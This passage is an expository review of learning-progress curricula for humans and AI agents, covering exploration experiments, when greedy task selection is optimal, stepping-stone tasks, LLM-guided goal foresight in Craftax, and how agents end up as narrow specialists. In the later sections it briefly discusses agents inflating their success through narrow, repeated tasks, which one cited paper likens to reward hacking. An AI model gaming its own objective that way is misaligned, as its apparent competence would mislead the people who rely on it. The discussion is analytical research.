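and set it to zero after the first success. Six different wrong recipes for a two-ingredient potion reduce the distance from 1 to 0.5, although the success rate has not moved.

Every model in the comparison included the success rate. The model that added latent progress described the students best, accounting for an estimated 63% of the sample. A version that also included a preference for potions with shared recipes accounted for 22%, and one that added ordinary learning progress to the success rate accounted for 12%. Success rate alone accounted for almost none. On average, students favoured potions with low success rates and little distance left. Habit could produce a similar pattern, because the more often someone picks a potion, the more recipes they rule out, but adding a tendency to repeat choices did not change which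 model fit best.

The game suited latent progress unusually well. Ordinary progress can't be measured before the first success, and after it the student knows the recipe permanently. A student can also count the remaining recipes, which is impossible for many real skills. A robot arm learning to stack blocks, for example, has no list of wrong movements to cross off. Still, the result suggests how people can keep going where an agent following a score-based progress rule would stop. It also fits an account by the psychologist Janet Metcalfe and colleagues, summarised in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, that people are likely to be curious when they feel they are on the verge of learning.

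### How widely people learn

The monster experiment offers the most direct evidence on whether following progress makes people broader or narrower. Ten and colleagues counted a family as mastered when someone got 13 of 15 successive guesses right. Of the 196 people who expected a test, 88 (45%) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 people (28%) without a learning goal. Those who succeeded usually chose families of intermediate difficulty. Among the rest, people who expected a test tended to choose families that were too hard, and people without a learning goal chose ones that were too easy.

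Of the people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates. The gap appeared after about 80 choices, when the second group chose the random family increasingly often.

This result is encouraging for the learning-progress rule, but the researchers did not assign anyone to follow it. They sorted people by the weights that best fitted their choices, and ability could have affected both the weights and the results. For example, someone who works out the third family's rule makes progress there, and so looks progress-driven if they stay, while someone who never works it out has no progress to follow. The comparison also provides little evidence about people who prefer easy activities, because both subgroups leaned towards hard ones.

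Molinaro and colleagues found four broad styles among the alchemists. In an unannounced final test, students had to make every potion, including ones they had neglected.

| Students | Typical choices | Success in free rounds | Success at the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | used shared recipes and learned most potions | 59% | 86% |
| 53 | favoured four-ingredient potions but struggled with them | 26% | 62% |
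| 39 | switched often and retained little | 18% | 27% |
| 8 | repeated a few potions they could already make | 67% | 46% |

The eight students in the last row resemble narrow specialists. They had the highest success rate while they could choose which potions to make, but their rate fell once they had to make all of them. Learning progress does not explain this behaviour well, since they could make no more progress on a potion they had already solved. The winning model fitted these students too, but it assigns a distance of zero both to a solved potion and to one whose recipes are almost exhausted. It therefore cannot easily distinguish a person who is approaching a solution from one who keeps repeating it.

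This style was rare among students but common among the language models tested on a text version of the game. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most either kept repeating one solved potion or performed surprisingly poorly. Runs of the same model also varied little, whereas people differed a good deal from one another.

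Leaving too soon can also limit learning. In *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Koolen and colleagues (2024) had 70 current or recent students play a longer hiding game. They asked parents to rate the students' insistence on sameness, a trait that includes a dislike of change, and received ratings for 42 students. Students with low ratings used progress from early on to decide when to leave an animal. Students with high ratings persisted at first and used progress only later, and their predictions improved more on every pattern except the unlearnable one. Progress may be too unreliable early on to guide the decision to leave. But the study measured how well students learned the patterns, not how many they mastered, and the link with better learning was not significant when students rated themselves.

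Several features of these experiments make narrowness hard to observe. Poli and colleagues excluded four adults who had stayed with one character throughout, and 15 children who had not played enough with all three. These exclusions made sense for studying how people switch, but they removed some of the narrowest explorers. Participants chose among three to six activities at a time, in sessions that lasted about an hour at most. In the monster game, people could master each learnable family fairly quickly, and after that, someone seeking progress had a reason to move on. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes growth in the strength of a person's skills from growth in their range. The activities in these experiments offered so little to learn that strengthening one skill could not occupy someone for long, whereas a musician can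 keep improving at one instrument for decades.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) scored people's exploration in an open-world game by what they achieved, then compared the scores with three possible drives. Both adults and children scored higher if they visited more varied situations or had more control over what happened next. Information gain, the drive closest to learning progress, was less closely related to the scores. A player can gain a lot of information by trying every action in every situation, even though most of those actions do nothing.

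## When choosing the fastest-improving task is the right choice

Whether an agent should follow learning progress depends on what it is supposed to achieve. A natural aim is total competence, the sum of the agent's success rates over a fixed set of tasks when its practice time runs out. A greedy agent, which always practises the task with the largest immediate gain, reaches the highest possible total in some circumstances. In others it falls far short, even though it measures every gain correctly.

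### The strategic student

*The Strategic Student Approach for Life-Long Exploration and Learning* (Lopes and Oudeyer, 2012) describes a student who must decide how to divide study time among several topics to get the highest mean score. This is the same problem as maximising total competence, because the mean is the total divided by the number of topics.

The greedy rule is optimal if the topics are independent, so that studying one has no effect on the others, and if each has diminishing returns, so that every hour on a topic adds less than the hour before. Suppose two topics offer these gains, in percentage points:

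| Topic | 1st hour | 2nd hour | 3rd hour | 4th hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

With five hours, a greedy student spends two on A, gaining 20 and 12, then three on B, gaining 10, 9 and 8, for a total of 59. No plan can beat this, because these are the five largest numbers in the table. With diminishing returns, the next hour in each topic is the most valuable one left in that topic, so the best of these is the most valuable hour left anywhere. Because the topics are independent, taking it doesn't change the gains available in the other topics. The student doesn't need to know the deadline, because if the exam came after three hours, the first three choices would still be the best three.

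*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) states the same result for slot machines whose payoffs can only fall as the gambler plays them. The greedy policy is optimal if the gambler knows the payoffs. When tasks take different amounts of time, the agent should compare gains per hour instead of gains per attempt. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) does this by dividing the progress from each training example by the time needed to process it.

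*Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey that Lopes co-wrote, summarises the solution as always studying the topic with the steepest learning curve. The student's time shifts from simpler topics to more complex ones, and when time is very short, the best plan can leave out some topics. With two hours, the student above would spend both on A. An agent with little time can therefore choose correctly and still end up with lopsided skills, because total competence includes no bonus for breadth.

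The greedy rule can do reasonably well even if the topics are not fully independent. Studying one topic may cover part of another, which leaves less to gain from the second. If everything the student learns can only shrink the remaining gains, the problem is called submodular. A 1978 theorem cited in the survey guarantees that greedy choices then achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This guarantee does not hold when learning one topic makes another more valuable. According to the survey, a greedy learner can do exponentially badly on some problems, worse even than one that explores at random.

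The rule can also fail if a single topic is slow to start. Suppose topic C offers gains of 1, 2 and then 40 points in its first three hours. The best five-hour plan is then three hours of C and two of A, for 75 points. The greedy student never starts C and still gets 59. With only two hours, C would not be worth starting, so the right choice now depends on the deadline.

*Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning* (Son and Sethi, 2006) shows that the best way to divide study time depends on the shape of the learning curve. When returns diminish from the start, the best plan gives more time to the items the learner knows least well. With S-shaped curves, the best plan varies with the available time in "complex and surprising ways". If payoffs keep rising with use, greedy choice is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, and *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) shows that the best policy is to stay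 with a single option.

A learner rarely knows the shape of its learning curve. Ten and colleagues note that the best division of study time is very sensitive to that shape, and they present recent progress as a realistic substitute for knowing it.

### Three conditions

An October 2026 analysis by Pappalardo and colleagues has nearly the same aim but lets practice on one task affect the others, as usually happens when a single neural network learns them all. Each task *k* has a weight *w*(*k*) for its importance, and the agent should maximise the weighted sum of its final success rates.

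Let *g*(*m*→*k*) be the expected change in success at task *k* after the next unit of practice on task *m*. Let *F*(*m*) be the weighted progress the agent can expect from all its later practice if it practises *m* now and chooses optimally afterwards. The full value of practising *m* is then

value(*m*) = *w*(*m*) *g*(*m*→*m*) + Σ *w*(*k*) *g*(*m*→*k*) + *F*(*m*),

where the sum covers every task *k* other than *m*. A greedy learning-progress rule considers only *g*(*m*→*m*), the task's own gain. Pappalardo and colleagues give three conditions that together make this sufficient:

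1. All tasks are equally important.
2. Practising one task has no immediate effect on performance at any other.
3. Practising a task does not change how much the agent can expect to gain from later practice.

Under the first condition, *w* is the same for every task, so it does not affect the ranking. Under the second, the sum is zero. Under the third, *F* is the same whatever the agent chooses now. When all three hold, the choices differ only in the task's own gain.

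If tasks differ in importance, the agent has to multiply the gain on each task by that task's weight. A gain of 2 points on a task with weight 5 is worth more than a gain of 8 points on a task with weight 1. This adjustment is easy to make if the designer knows the weights.

If practice on one task immediately affects performance on others, the total change across all tasks matters too. Suppose an hour on one task raises its success rate by 5 percentage points but lowers three others by 2 points each, while an hour on a second task raises its success rate by 3 points and three others by 1 point each. The greedy rule picks the first task, which lowers the total by 1 point, although the second would have raised it by 6.

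To avoid this mistake, the agent has to know how each piece of practice affects everything else. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* calls such measurements usually computationally undesirable, or even impossible, and so uses local measures of progress. *Actor-Curator* (2026), a method for selecting training problems, instead aims to maximise the sum of the gains in overall performance from one update to the next. These gains include the immediate effects on other tasks, but if the agent measures them straight after an update, they still leave out *F*.

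*F* is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on everything the agent does in the rest of its training. It is also the term that captures the value of a stepping stone.

The three conditions are sufficient for the greedy choice to be optimal, but not necessary. Diminishing returns violate the third condition, since an hour on topic A reduces what the next hour on A can add. The greedy student still chooses optimally, because postponing an hour of study doesn't reduce what it adds, and no later hour on a topic adds more than an earlier one. The greedy choice can fail when practice raises later gains.

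### Using the past as a forecast

So far, the greedy agent has known how much it would gain from the next hour. A real agent has only its estimate of past progress, and the error in that estimate has two parts:

estimated progress − true next gain = measurement noise + (past rate − next gain).

When returns diminish smoothly, the difference between the past rate and the next gain matters little. Suppose the student tries A and B for one hour each, then always picks the topic that gained most in its latest hour. The trial hours bring 20 points for A and 10 for B. The student spends the next two hours on A, gaining 12 and 7, and the last hour on B, gaining 9. The total is 58, one point short of the best plan. Each topic's latest gain overestimates its next one, but the student spends only one hour too many on A, because that hour's gain of 7 is less than B's latest gain of 10.

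With topic C in the set, the same method does much worse. The trial hours bring 20, 10 and 1 points, and the student spends the last two hours on A for another 12 and 7. The total is 50, against a possible 75. The student measured C's early progress correctly, but that measurement doesn't predict the 40 points C would bring in its third hour.

### A stepping stone over 30 hours

The effect on later learning can be much larger than any immediate gain. Suppose a robot arm has 30 hours to practise and can choose between two groups of tasks. One unit of competence means raising one task's success rate from 0% to 100%, or two tasks' rates from 0% to 50% each.

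In the first group, the arm learns to grasp objects of slightly different shapes, which adds 0.05 units an hour for as long as it continues but doesn't lead to any new tasks. In the second group, the arm learns to handle a screwdriver. This adds only 0.02 an hour for 10 hours and then nothing, but it lets the arm start learning a group of assembly tasks that adds 0.20 an hour.

| Plan | Gain | Total |
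|---|---|---|
| Dead end for 30 hours | 30 × 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Stepping stone for 10 hours, then assembly for 20 | 10 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.20 | 4.2 |

The greedy agent compares the two rates of improvement, 0.05 and 0.02, and practises grasping because its rate is higher. An hour later the rates are unchanged, so it chooses grasping again. It never finds the second path, even though its measurements are correct throughout.

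The full formula correctly favors the screwdriver in the first hour. If the arm starts with the screwdriver, it gains 0.02 now and can gain 4.18 over the remaining 29 hours, for a total of 4.20. If it starts with grasping, it gains 0.05 now but at most 4.00 afterwards, because it has one hour less for assembly, for a total of 4.05. A single greedy choice therefore lowers the total by only 0.15, but the agent repeats it until the better path is no longer worth taking.

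The deadline matters here, as it did for topic C. With 12 hours, both plans give 0.6, and with less time, grasping is better. An agent therefore can't tell whether a stepping stone is worth the time unless it knows roughly how long it has. The greedy rule ignores the deadline, which was an advantage when returns were diminishing.

Choosing partly at random, the usual protection against a bad estimate, helps little in this example. If the agent makes 20% of its choices at random between the two available groups, it spends about 3 of its 30 hours on the screwdriver and would need about 100 hours to reach assembly. If it divides its time in proportion to progress, it would reach assembly after 35 hours. An agent that ignored progress and split its time evenly among the available groups would start on assembly after 20 hours and finish with about 1.53 units, just ahead of the greedy agent.

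### Estimating where practice leads

An agent that could predict what the screwdriver leads to would not have to discover it by chance. Pappalardo and colleagues tested whether a large language model could make such predictions. They used 256 goals in *Craftax*, giving 65,280 ordered pairs in which practice on one goal might help with another. Measuring every effect experimentally would take much more training, so they instead gave Gemini 3.7 Flash descriptions of the game, the goals and the learner, and collected its judgements before training began.

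The first set of judgements concerned downstream value. For each pair of goals, the model judged whether learning the first would improve performance on the second or make later practice on it more productive. Each positive judgement became a link in a network of goals. The researchers repeated this five times with the goals in different orders, and set each link's strength to the share of repetitions that included it.

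A goal's downstream value depends on the unsolved goals that lie within two links of it. Each of these contributes its own importance multiplied by the strength of the best path to it, and each link on the path reduces the contribution by a further factor of 0.3. If all five repetitions linked having 32 pieces of wood to having 64, for example, the path strength would be 0.3. A path of two equally certain links would have a strength of 0.09. The agent then scored each goal as

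√|learning progress| × (importance + downstream value),

with the two terms in brackets first scaled to comparable sizes. Under this score, a small amount of progress on the screwdriver could outrank faster progress at grasping.

If the agent has never made progress on a goal, multiplying by progress still gives zero. The second set of judgements, about feasibility, was meant to solve this problem. The language model either classed a goal as one that a beginner could start practising directly or listed one to three other goals that the learner should be able to achieve first. The feasibility score was the average of the learner's current success rates on those prerequisites, so it rose as the learner became ready for the goal. If the model listed two prerequisites and the learner succeeded at them 80% and 40% of the time, the score would be 0.6. The score applied only to goals that the learner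 achieved at most 5% of the time.

The full method chose 80% of its goals by progress score, 10% from feasible goals and 10% at random. The baseline used a standard absolute-progress rule, like that of Matiisen and colleagues, and chose 20% of its goals at random. Both methods updated their estimates of success and progress during training, but the language model's judgements stayed fixed. Those judgements also covered only helpful effects, so the full method could not predict that practising one goal would damage another skill.

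### Learning a single goal

*Craftax* generates a new world for each episode. A player starts on the surface with nothing and can descend through eight more floors. The 256 goals ranged from having one piece of wood to reaching the last floor. The agent received a reward of 1 for achieving its current goal and no other reward. It read each goal as a short text, and one neural network with about six million parameters learned all of them.

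In the first experiment, only one goal counted, and the agent could use the other 255 as preparation. Placing a furnace shows why preparation matters. The player needs a stone, which it can mine only with a pickaxe. Making the pickaxe requires wood and a nearby crafting table, which also requires wood. A reward given only for placing the furnace is therefore very sparse.

The table shows average success after about 1.5 billion steps, over five runs per method.

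| Target | Target practice only | Progress rule | Progress rule with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Dungeon, the first floor underground | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Defeat a skeleton | 0% | similar to foresight | 67% |

On the skeleton, the agent with foresight reached 50% success earlier than the agent without it in every pair of runs, but both finished at a similar level.

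This comparison put the plain progress rule at a disadvantage because only the target had any weight. The agent had no reason to prefer one kind of preparation to another until it started to improve at the target itself. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore also ran the plain rule with half the weight on the target and half spread over the other goals. The agent now learned to defeat a skeleton sooner, though still later than with foresight. It did worse at reaching the Dungeon and still never succeeded with the wood or the furnace. Rewarding progress in general was not enough because most of the goals the agent could improve on did not lead to the target.

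Downstream value contributed more than feasibility. Methods without it had no success on the wood or furnace targets by the end of training. In the best run on the wood target, the agent with foresight practised collecting smaller amounts while it still had no success at collecting 64 pieces, then shifted to the target as it became reliable at the smaller amounts. Adding feasibility led to earlier improvement on some targets but later improvement on the furnace, and the early gains did not consistently lead to better final results.

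The researchers also shuffled the goal labels in the network of links, which should have made its guidance useless. Some of the benefit remained, but in the successful runs the shuffled links happened to assign substantial value to a real prerequisite, such as making the wooden pickaxe needed for the furnace. This suggests that foresight can be quite inaccurate and still help, as long as it favors the right prerequisite.

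On the Dungeon target, the agent's success depended on how many links ahead the method looked. After a third of the training, the success rate was 12% with one link, 2% with the standard two, and less than 1% with three. By the end, it was only 16% with one link, compared with 44% with two and 54% with three. This resembles the choice between the dead end and the screwdriver, where the better path starts out behind. But the final results with two or three links varied by more than 25 percentage points from run to run, so five runs are too few to establish which of the two is better.

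The choice of targets also favoured clear results. The researchers first tried six candidates with one run per method and dropped the two on which no method had any success at the end. They included the first runs on the other four in the reported averages. The differences on the furnace and the Dungeon are too large for these choices to explain, but the four targets do not show how often foresight would help with a goal picked at random.

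### Learning all 256 goals

In the second experiment, every goal had equal weight, so the agent was maximising total competence. The plain progress rule did better than choosing goals evenly or choosing goals with a success rate between 10% and 90%. It did so even though the goals depended on one another and a single network learned them all, which violates the second and third conditions. The greedy criterion can therefore be useful well outside the conditions that make it optimal, at least when the agent also makes some random choices.

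Foresight added little to this for the basic learner. It sped up early training modestly, but the two methods finished at about the same level. They also learned nearly the same goals. In matching runs, about 94% of the goals that either method achieved were achieved by both.

Pappalardo and colleagues then let the learner reuse its skills. While pursuing one goal, it could switch to the behaviour it had learned for another and follow that for 32 steps before returning to the first. For example, a learner trying to place a furnace could use what it had learned about making a pickaxe. The behaviour for any goal became available for reuse once the learner's estimated success rate on that goal reached one third.

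With this learner, foresight raised average success from 25.5% to 31.3%. It also raised the share of goals with any success from 31.6% to 41.3%, or from about 81 goals to about 106. The second measure sets a low standard, since it counts a goal if the agent achieved it even once in 128 test episodes, but the rise in average success shows that the gain was not limited to occasional lucky successes.

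Reusing skills mattered more than foresight. In a check with three runs, the basic learner with foresight averaged only about 13% success, roughly half of what the skill-reusing learner achieved without foresight. The two improvements probably also depend on each other. For the basic learner, practice on one goal helped with another only by changing the shared network. A learner that could call up its skills directly could potentially use any goal it achieved a third of the time to help reach the others, so it had more to gain from choosing goals for what they made possible.

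## How the objective can produce narrow specialists

Choosing goals for what they make possible can raise an agent's total competence, but a broad agent and a narrow one can have the same total. Suppose there are ten tasks. A specialist always succeeds at three of them and never at the rest, while a generalist succeeds half the time at six and never at the other four. Both have a total competence of 3. If both began with no skills, they have also made the same total progress, so maximising summed progress favours neither result. If coverage means the share of tasks with at least 50% success, the specialist covers 30% and the generalist 60%. If the threshold is 80%, the specialist still covers 30% and the generalist covers 0%.

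Measuring learning progress more accurately would not change this, because learning progress is a score for a single task or region. Diversity can only describe a collection of outcomes, as Colas and colleagues point out in their survey of agents that set their own goals.

An agent that perfectly maximises learning progress will become broad if it has a fixed list of learnable tasks and enough time, because it makes the most total progress by mastering every task. It can become narrow when time is short, when practice in one domain speeds up later learning there, or when a domain never runs out of things to learn. An agent that has to estimate its progress can also become narrow by mistake, because it sees no progress on tasks it has neglected, or because it mistakes forgetting and relearning for progress.

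### Short time and unequal aptitude

*How to Use Our Talents Based on Information Theory* (Chiani, 2010) works out how a person should divide time among activities when some come more easily than others. After time *t* on an activity, the result is log(1 + *at*), where *a* is the person's aptitude for it. Further practice adds *a*/(1 + *at*) per unit of time, a rate that equals *a* at the start and falls as *t* grows.

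In the best division of time, all the activities that the person practises end with the same rate of gain. If they didn't, moving time from a slower one to a faster one would raise the total. Writing λ for this final rate, each activity gets

*t* = 1/λ − 1/*a*,

or nothing if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the aptitudes are 4, 2 and 0.5 and the person has one unit of time. The solution is 1/λ = 0.875, which gives 0.625 units to the activity with aptitude 4 and 0.375 to the one with aptitude 2. At that point both still offer a gain of about 1.14 per unit of time. The remaining activity never offers more than 0.5, so it gets nothing.

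Chiani compares the calculation to pouring water into a container with an uneven floor. The height of the floor under each activity is 1/*a*, which is 0.25, 0.5 and 2 in this example. One unit of water rises to a height of 0.875 and leaves the highest part of the floor dry. To reach a height of 2, the water must be 1.75 deep over the first activity and 1.5 deep over the second, which takes 3.25 units.

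| Total time | Aptitude 4 | Aptitude 2 | Aptitude 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 3.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.75 | 2.25 |

A greedy agent that knows its rates of gain arrives at the same division. It practises the easiest activity until the rate there falls to 2, then alternates between that activity and the next. Boredom works as intended, but the agent ignores the third activity until its total practice time passes 3.25 units. Adding ten more activities with an aptitude of 0.5 would not change that threshold, so the agent would practise only two of the thirteen activities before reaching it.

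The agent is right by its own standard, because its division of one unit of time gives a total of 1.81 (using natural logarithms), while an even split gives 1.51. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about people. Mastering every task could take an infinite amount of time, and lifespans are limited, so some people can solve problems that others cannot. More time partly corrects this narrowness. With ten units, the agent divides its time fairly evenly, but its results are still uneven, at 2.83, 2.14 and 0.75.

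### When practice speeds up later learning

Chiani's formula assumes that every hour on an activity adds less than the hour before. Within a domain, though, learning one skill often makes the next easier to learn, so the gains can rise for a while.

Suppose an agent can practise in domain A, where the first hour yields a gain of 0.10 points, or in domain B, where it yields 0.09. The scale has no maximum. Each hour of practice in a domain either raises or lowers the next gain there by 5%, and doesn't affect the other domain. The table shows the gains available in A in each case.

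| Hours already spent on A | Next gain, 5% growth | Next gain, 5% decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 0.1050 | 0.0950 |
| 2 | 0.1103 | 0.0903 |
| 3 | 0.1158 | 0.0857 |

With decay, the gain from A falls below 0.09 after three hours and the agent switches to B. It then alternates, and after 20 hours it has spent 11 on A and 9 on B. With growth, each hour on A increases the gain from the next, so the agent never switches. After 20 hours, the gain from another hour would be 0.27 on A and still 0.09 on B.

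In both cases the agent reaches the highest possible total. With decay, it gains 1.53 points in 20 hours, compared with 1.28 if it had spent them all in A. With growth, it gains 3.31 points by staying in A, compared with 2.39 if it had spent ten hours in each domain. An agent that looked further ahead would make the same choice. The greedy agent's neglect of a stepping stone is different because it lowers the total.

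Growth also makes the result sensitive to chance. If the agent happens to spend its first three hours on B, the next hour on B will yield 0.104, more than the 0.10 from A, so its selection rule will keep it on B. This lock-in means that two identical agents could become specialists in different domains because of a few early choices.

### When boredom helps

Boredom corrects this kind of specialisation if the gains in the favoured domain fall below those the agent can see elsewhere while it still has time to learn something else. Real learning curves often rise and then level off, so the correction may come late. Suppose the gains in A grow by 5% an hour for 30 hours and then shrink by 5% an hour. They peak at 0.43 and take another 31 hours to fall below 0.09. An agent with 100 hours would have 39 left when it first tried B, and one with 50 hours would never try it.

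The gains may also stop falling before the agent has a reason to leave. If progress in A levels off at 0.091 an hour, the agent stays there permanently. By the usual definition it has been bored for most of that time, because A offers less than it used to. But the agent chooses by comparing domains, so a domain that always offers slightly more than the alternatives can hold it as firmly as one whose gains keep growing.

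### Domains that never run out

An agent can keep making learning progress in a single domain if that domain contains endless small variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. The agent eventually gets bored with each arrangement, but then moves on to another much like it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this problem in *Crafter*, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. They selected 15 tasks that they considered interesting, such as collecting materials and making tools. They then added 1,023 extremely difficult tasks and 90 "boring" ones, which repeated interesting tasks with different numbers, such as collecting between two and ten pieces of wood. An agent that chooses tasks by absolute learning progress should avoid the extremely difficult ones, but it cannot distinguish an interesting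 task from a repeat. If the 105 easier tasks all showed the same progress, an agent that chose tasks in proportion to progress would spend 86% of its practice on the repeats.

An agent whose curriculum also used a language model to identify boring tasks did better than one guided by progress alone. This supports the idea that repeats can distract a progress-seeking agent. But the list of repeats was finite, so the agent could eventually have mastered them all and moved on. The experiment shows that diluting a curriculum can hurt performance, but it didn't test a domain where the tasks never run out.

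The way the designer divides up the tasks therefore affects what the agent learns. If the list contains 200 ways to grasp an object and one way to assemble a chair, grasping can contribute 200 units to total competence and assembly only one. Designers of agents that invent their own tasks face the same problem. *SimSkill* (2026), which describes a language-model agent that teaches itself to run traffic simulations, warns that such an agent could collect repeated positive verdicts from a narrow family of tasks without expanding its competence. The paper compares this to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its designers intended.

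In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Anatoly Belikov calls a related group of failures "camping on a toy". In his main example, an agent is rewarded for empowerment, which is how much its actions influence what it observes next. The agent may spend all its time flipping a switch with many settings, because the switch responds immediately and predictably. In another example, an agent is rewarded for learning skills that a second network can tell apart. If it starts at the centre of a circle, it can earn this reward by taking a small step in a different direction for each skill, without exploring the rest of the circle.

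Belikov argues that all rewards based on information have this problem and that changing the agent probably cannot solve it. This seems too strong for learning progress. Once the agent's model predicts every setting of the switch, the reward from it disappears. A toy could hold a progress-seeking agent only if there were always something new to learn from it.

Constraints from outside the agent might also help prevent narrow specialization. If every action uses energy, and low energy makes movements weaker and less precise, an agent has to leave its toy to find food. Other agents might also disturb it or compete for the toy. But Belikov notes that this may fail if the others behave predictably or divide up the toys. Belikov proposes testing these ideas in a simulated world of predators and prey, but has not yet reported results.

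Leaving one toy is also not enough to keep an agent developing. Belikov describes an agent that makes images and receives rewards for control, structure and variety. It could find a limited set of patterns that score well and cycle through them forever. Belikov argues that the agent needs a growing supply of challenges to keep producing something new. These could come from competing agents that develop together, from automatically generated environments, or from objectives that change when a behaviour becomes common.

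### Tasks with no record of progress

An agent can also stay narrow because a task it has not begun to learn shows no progress, just like an impossible one. Boredom with the current domain does not help the agent tell unlearned tasks from impossible ones.

Random choices can eventually provide the missing evidence, but this takes longer as the number of tasks grows. Suppose an agent succeeds at a new task 1% of the time and makes one choice in ten at random. With ten tasks, it randomly picks each one about once every 100 choices, so its first success at a given task takes about 10,000 choices on average. With 1,000 tasks, it takes about a million.

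Even then, one success may not be enough to change the agent's choices, because the new task has to produce more progress than the tasks the agent already practises. If practice has been speeding up learning in a favourite domain, a new task needs more and more progress to be chosen. In the example with 5% growth, B would have needed just over 0.10 an hour to beat A at the start, but would need more than 0.27 after 20 hours.

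### Forgetting and relearning

Absolute learning progress creates a different risk, because a skill that the agent keeps losing and regaining always has a high score.

Suppose two skills share a neural network, and practising either one damages the other. During each block of practice, one rises from 50% to 80% success and the other falls from 80% to 50%, so both show an absolute change of 30 percentage points. A third skill would improve by 10 points per block of practice, but a greedy agent never practises it, and an agent that chooses skills in proportion to their absolute change gives it only 14% of its practice. After 100 blocks of alternating between the first two skills, the greedy agent has recorded 6,000 points of absolute progress but is no more competent than when it began.

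The problem comes from using absolute progress to estimate the value of practice. When a skill declines, practising it is worthwhile if the agent can then retain it, but not if the next block of practice on something else will erase it again.

Such cycles are probably not common. In OpenAI's *Minecraft* study, rewarding absolute progress ended the repeated forgetting. A cycle would be permanent only if two skills interfered so strongly that one network could not retain both.

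### Does seeking progress lead to breadth?

In *Subjective functions*, the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman proposes several criteria for a good way of choosing goals. The agent should cover the space of goals broadly and not cycle among a few. Gershman accepts that a specialist may do perfectly well in its niche, but notes that researchers generally think general intelligence requires broad coverage. The agent should also expand its coverage efficiently, by choosing goals it can achieve and moving on quickly once it has achieved them. The method should need little extra computation, be hard for the agent to game by deceiving itself, and not depend on arbitrary details of how the designer describes the world.

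Gershman's own proposal is to choose goals by expected prediction error. For a given goal, this is

(the reward the agent can really expect) − (the reward it currently predicts).

The agent favors goals that will turn out better than it predicts. Once it can reach a goal reliably and its predictions have caught up, the difference between outcome and prediction is zero, and the agent no longer favors that goal. Unlike absolute learning progress, this difference is negative for goals that turn out worse than predicted, so the agent does not favor those goals either.

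Scoring goals by expected prediction error prevents the agent from repeating a single mastered goal, but it does not guarantee broad coverage because, like learning progress, it scores one goal at a time. Suppose the agent has just mastered a goal. A close variant of that goal has a true value of 0.8 and a predicted value of 0.6, while an unrelated goal has a true value of 0.2 and a predicted value of 0.1. The variant scores 0.2 and the unrelated goal 0.1, so the agent chooses the variant. Gershman argues that expected prediction error encourages coverage but leaves experiments on how well it does so to future work.

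Gershman also points out that committing to one goal at a time can help an agent when many goals compete for attention, computing power is scarce or rewards are rare. An agent that left every goal as soon as its progress slowed might never finish anything difficult. But an agent that commits to one goal may also persist with a poor choice, as people often do.

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, is more optimistic about learning progress and proposes it as the single core objective for people and machines. In this research agenda, an agent's reward is the improvement in its predictions over a recent stretch of experience, minus penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering. The agent's sensors, memory, computing power or means of acting can limit its progress, and Csaky argues that it should put resources into relaxing whichever limit most restricts its future progress.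 Trying to predict further and further ahead should eventually lead the agent to study subjects such as mathematics and physics, which describe many observations compactly.

Csaky's first hypothesis is that, across a substantial range of tasks, whatever increases an agent's learning progress also tends to increase its useful control over its environment, and vice versa. Csaky does not expect this to hold everywhere, since some things are easy to predict but impossible to control. Evidence against the hypothesis would include better prediction without better control on important tasks, or better control at the expense of prediction. Csaky plans to test the hypothesis first in small simulated worlds and has no results yet.

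Even if the hypothesis is correct, it connects prediction with control, not with breadth. A robot that keeps getting better at predicting and controlling the objects on one table would fit the hypothesis. The reward also covers only what the agent has recently experienced, so an agent loses no reward by making poor predictions about places it never visits. The argument about investing in new abilities applies only to an agent that plans ahead. A greedy agent would not spend an hour fitting a new camera if the camera brought no progress during that hour.

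*Agent-centric learning* (2025) argues that seeking learning progress gives an agent a more accurate model of its current environment but does not fully address how to build knowledge that will help it adapt to other environments. On this view, even an agent that had explored its whole environment could prove to be narrow in a different one.

### The dispute over specialists and generalists

Researchers also disagree about whether breadth should be the aim. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that an increasingly general intelligence can arise only through open-ended exploration, a never-ending search for new challenges. An agent that keeps finding new challenges and retains what it learns should eventually acquire a wide range of abilities. They also warn that when an agent learns from its own experience, behaviour that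 is only locally good can reinforce itself and keep the agent from finding better behaviour.

Jiang and colleagues recommend that agents explore the tasks where they have the most potential to improve, which is close to the learning-progress rule. They see the problem as the supply of tasks, not the rule for choosing among them. An agent that chooses well within a fixed simulator can learn only what the simulator contains, so they propose an outer process that keeps looking for new data and new environments. They assume that the agent keeps its old skills and can explore indefinitely, but an agent with limited time and a network that forgets may not be able to do either.

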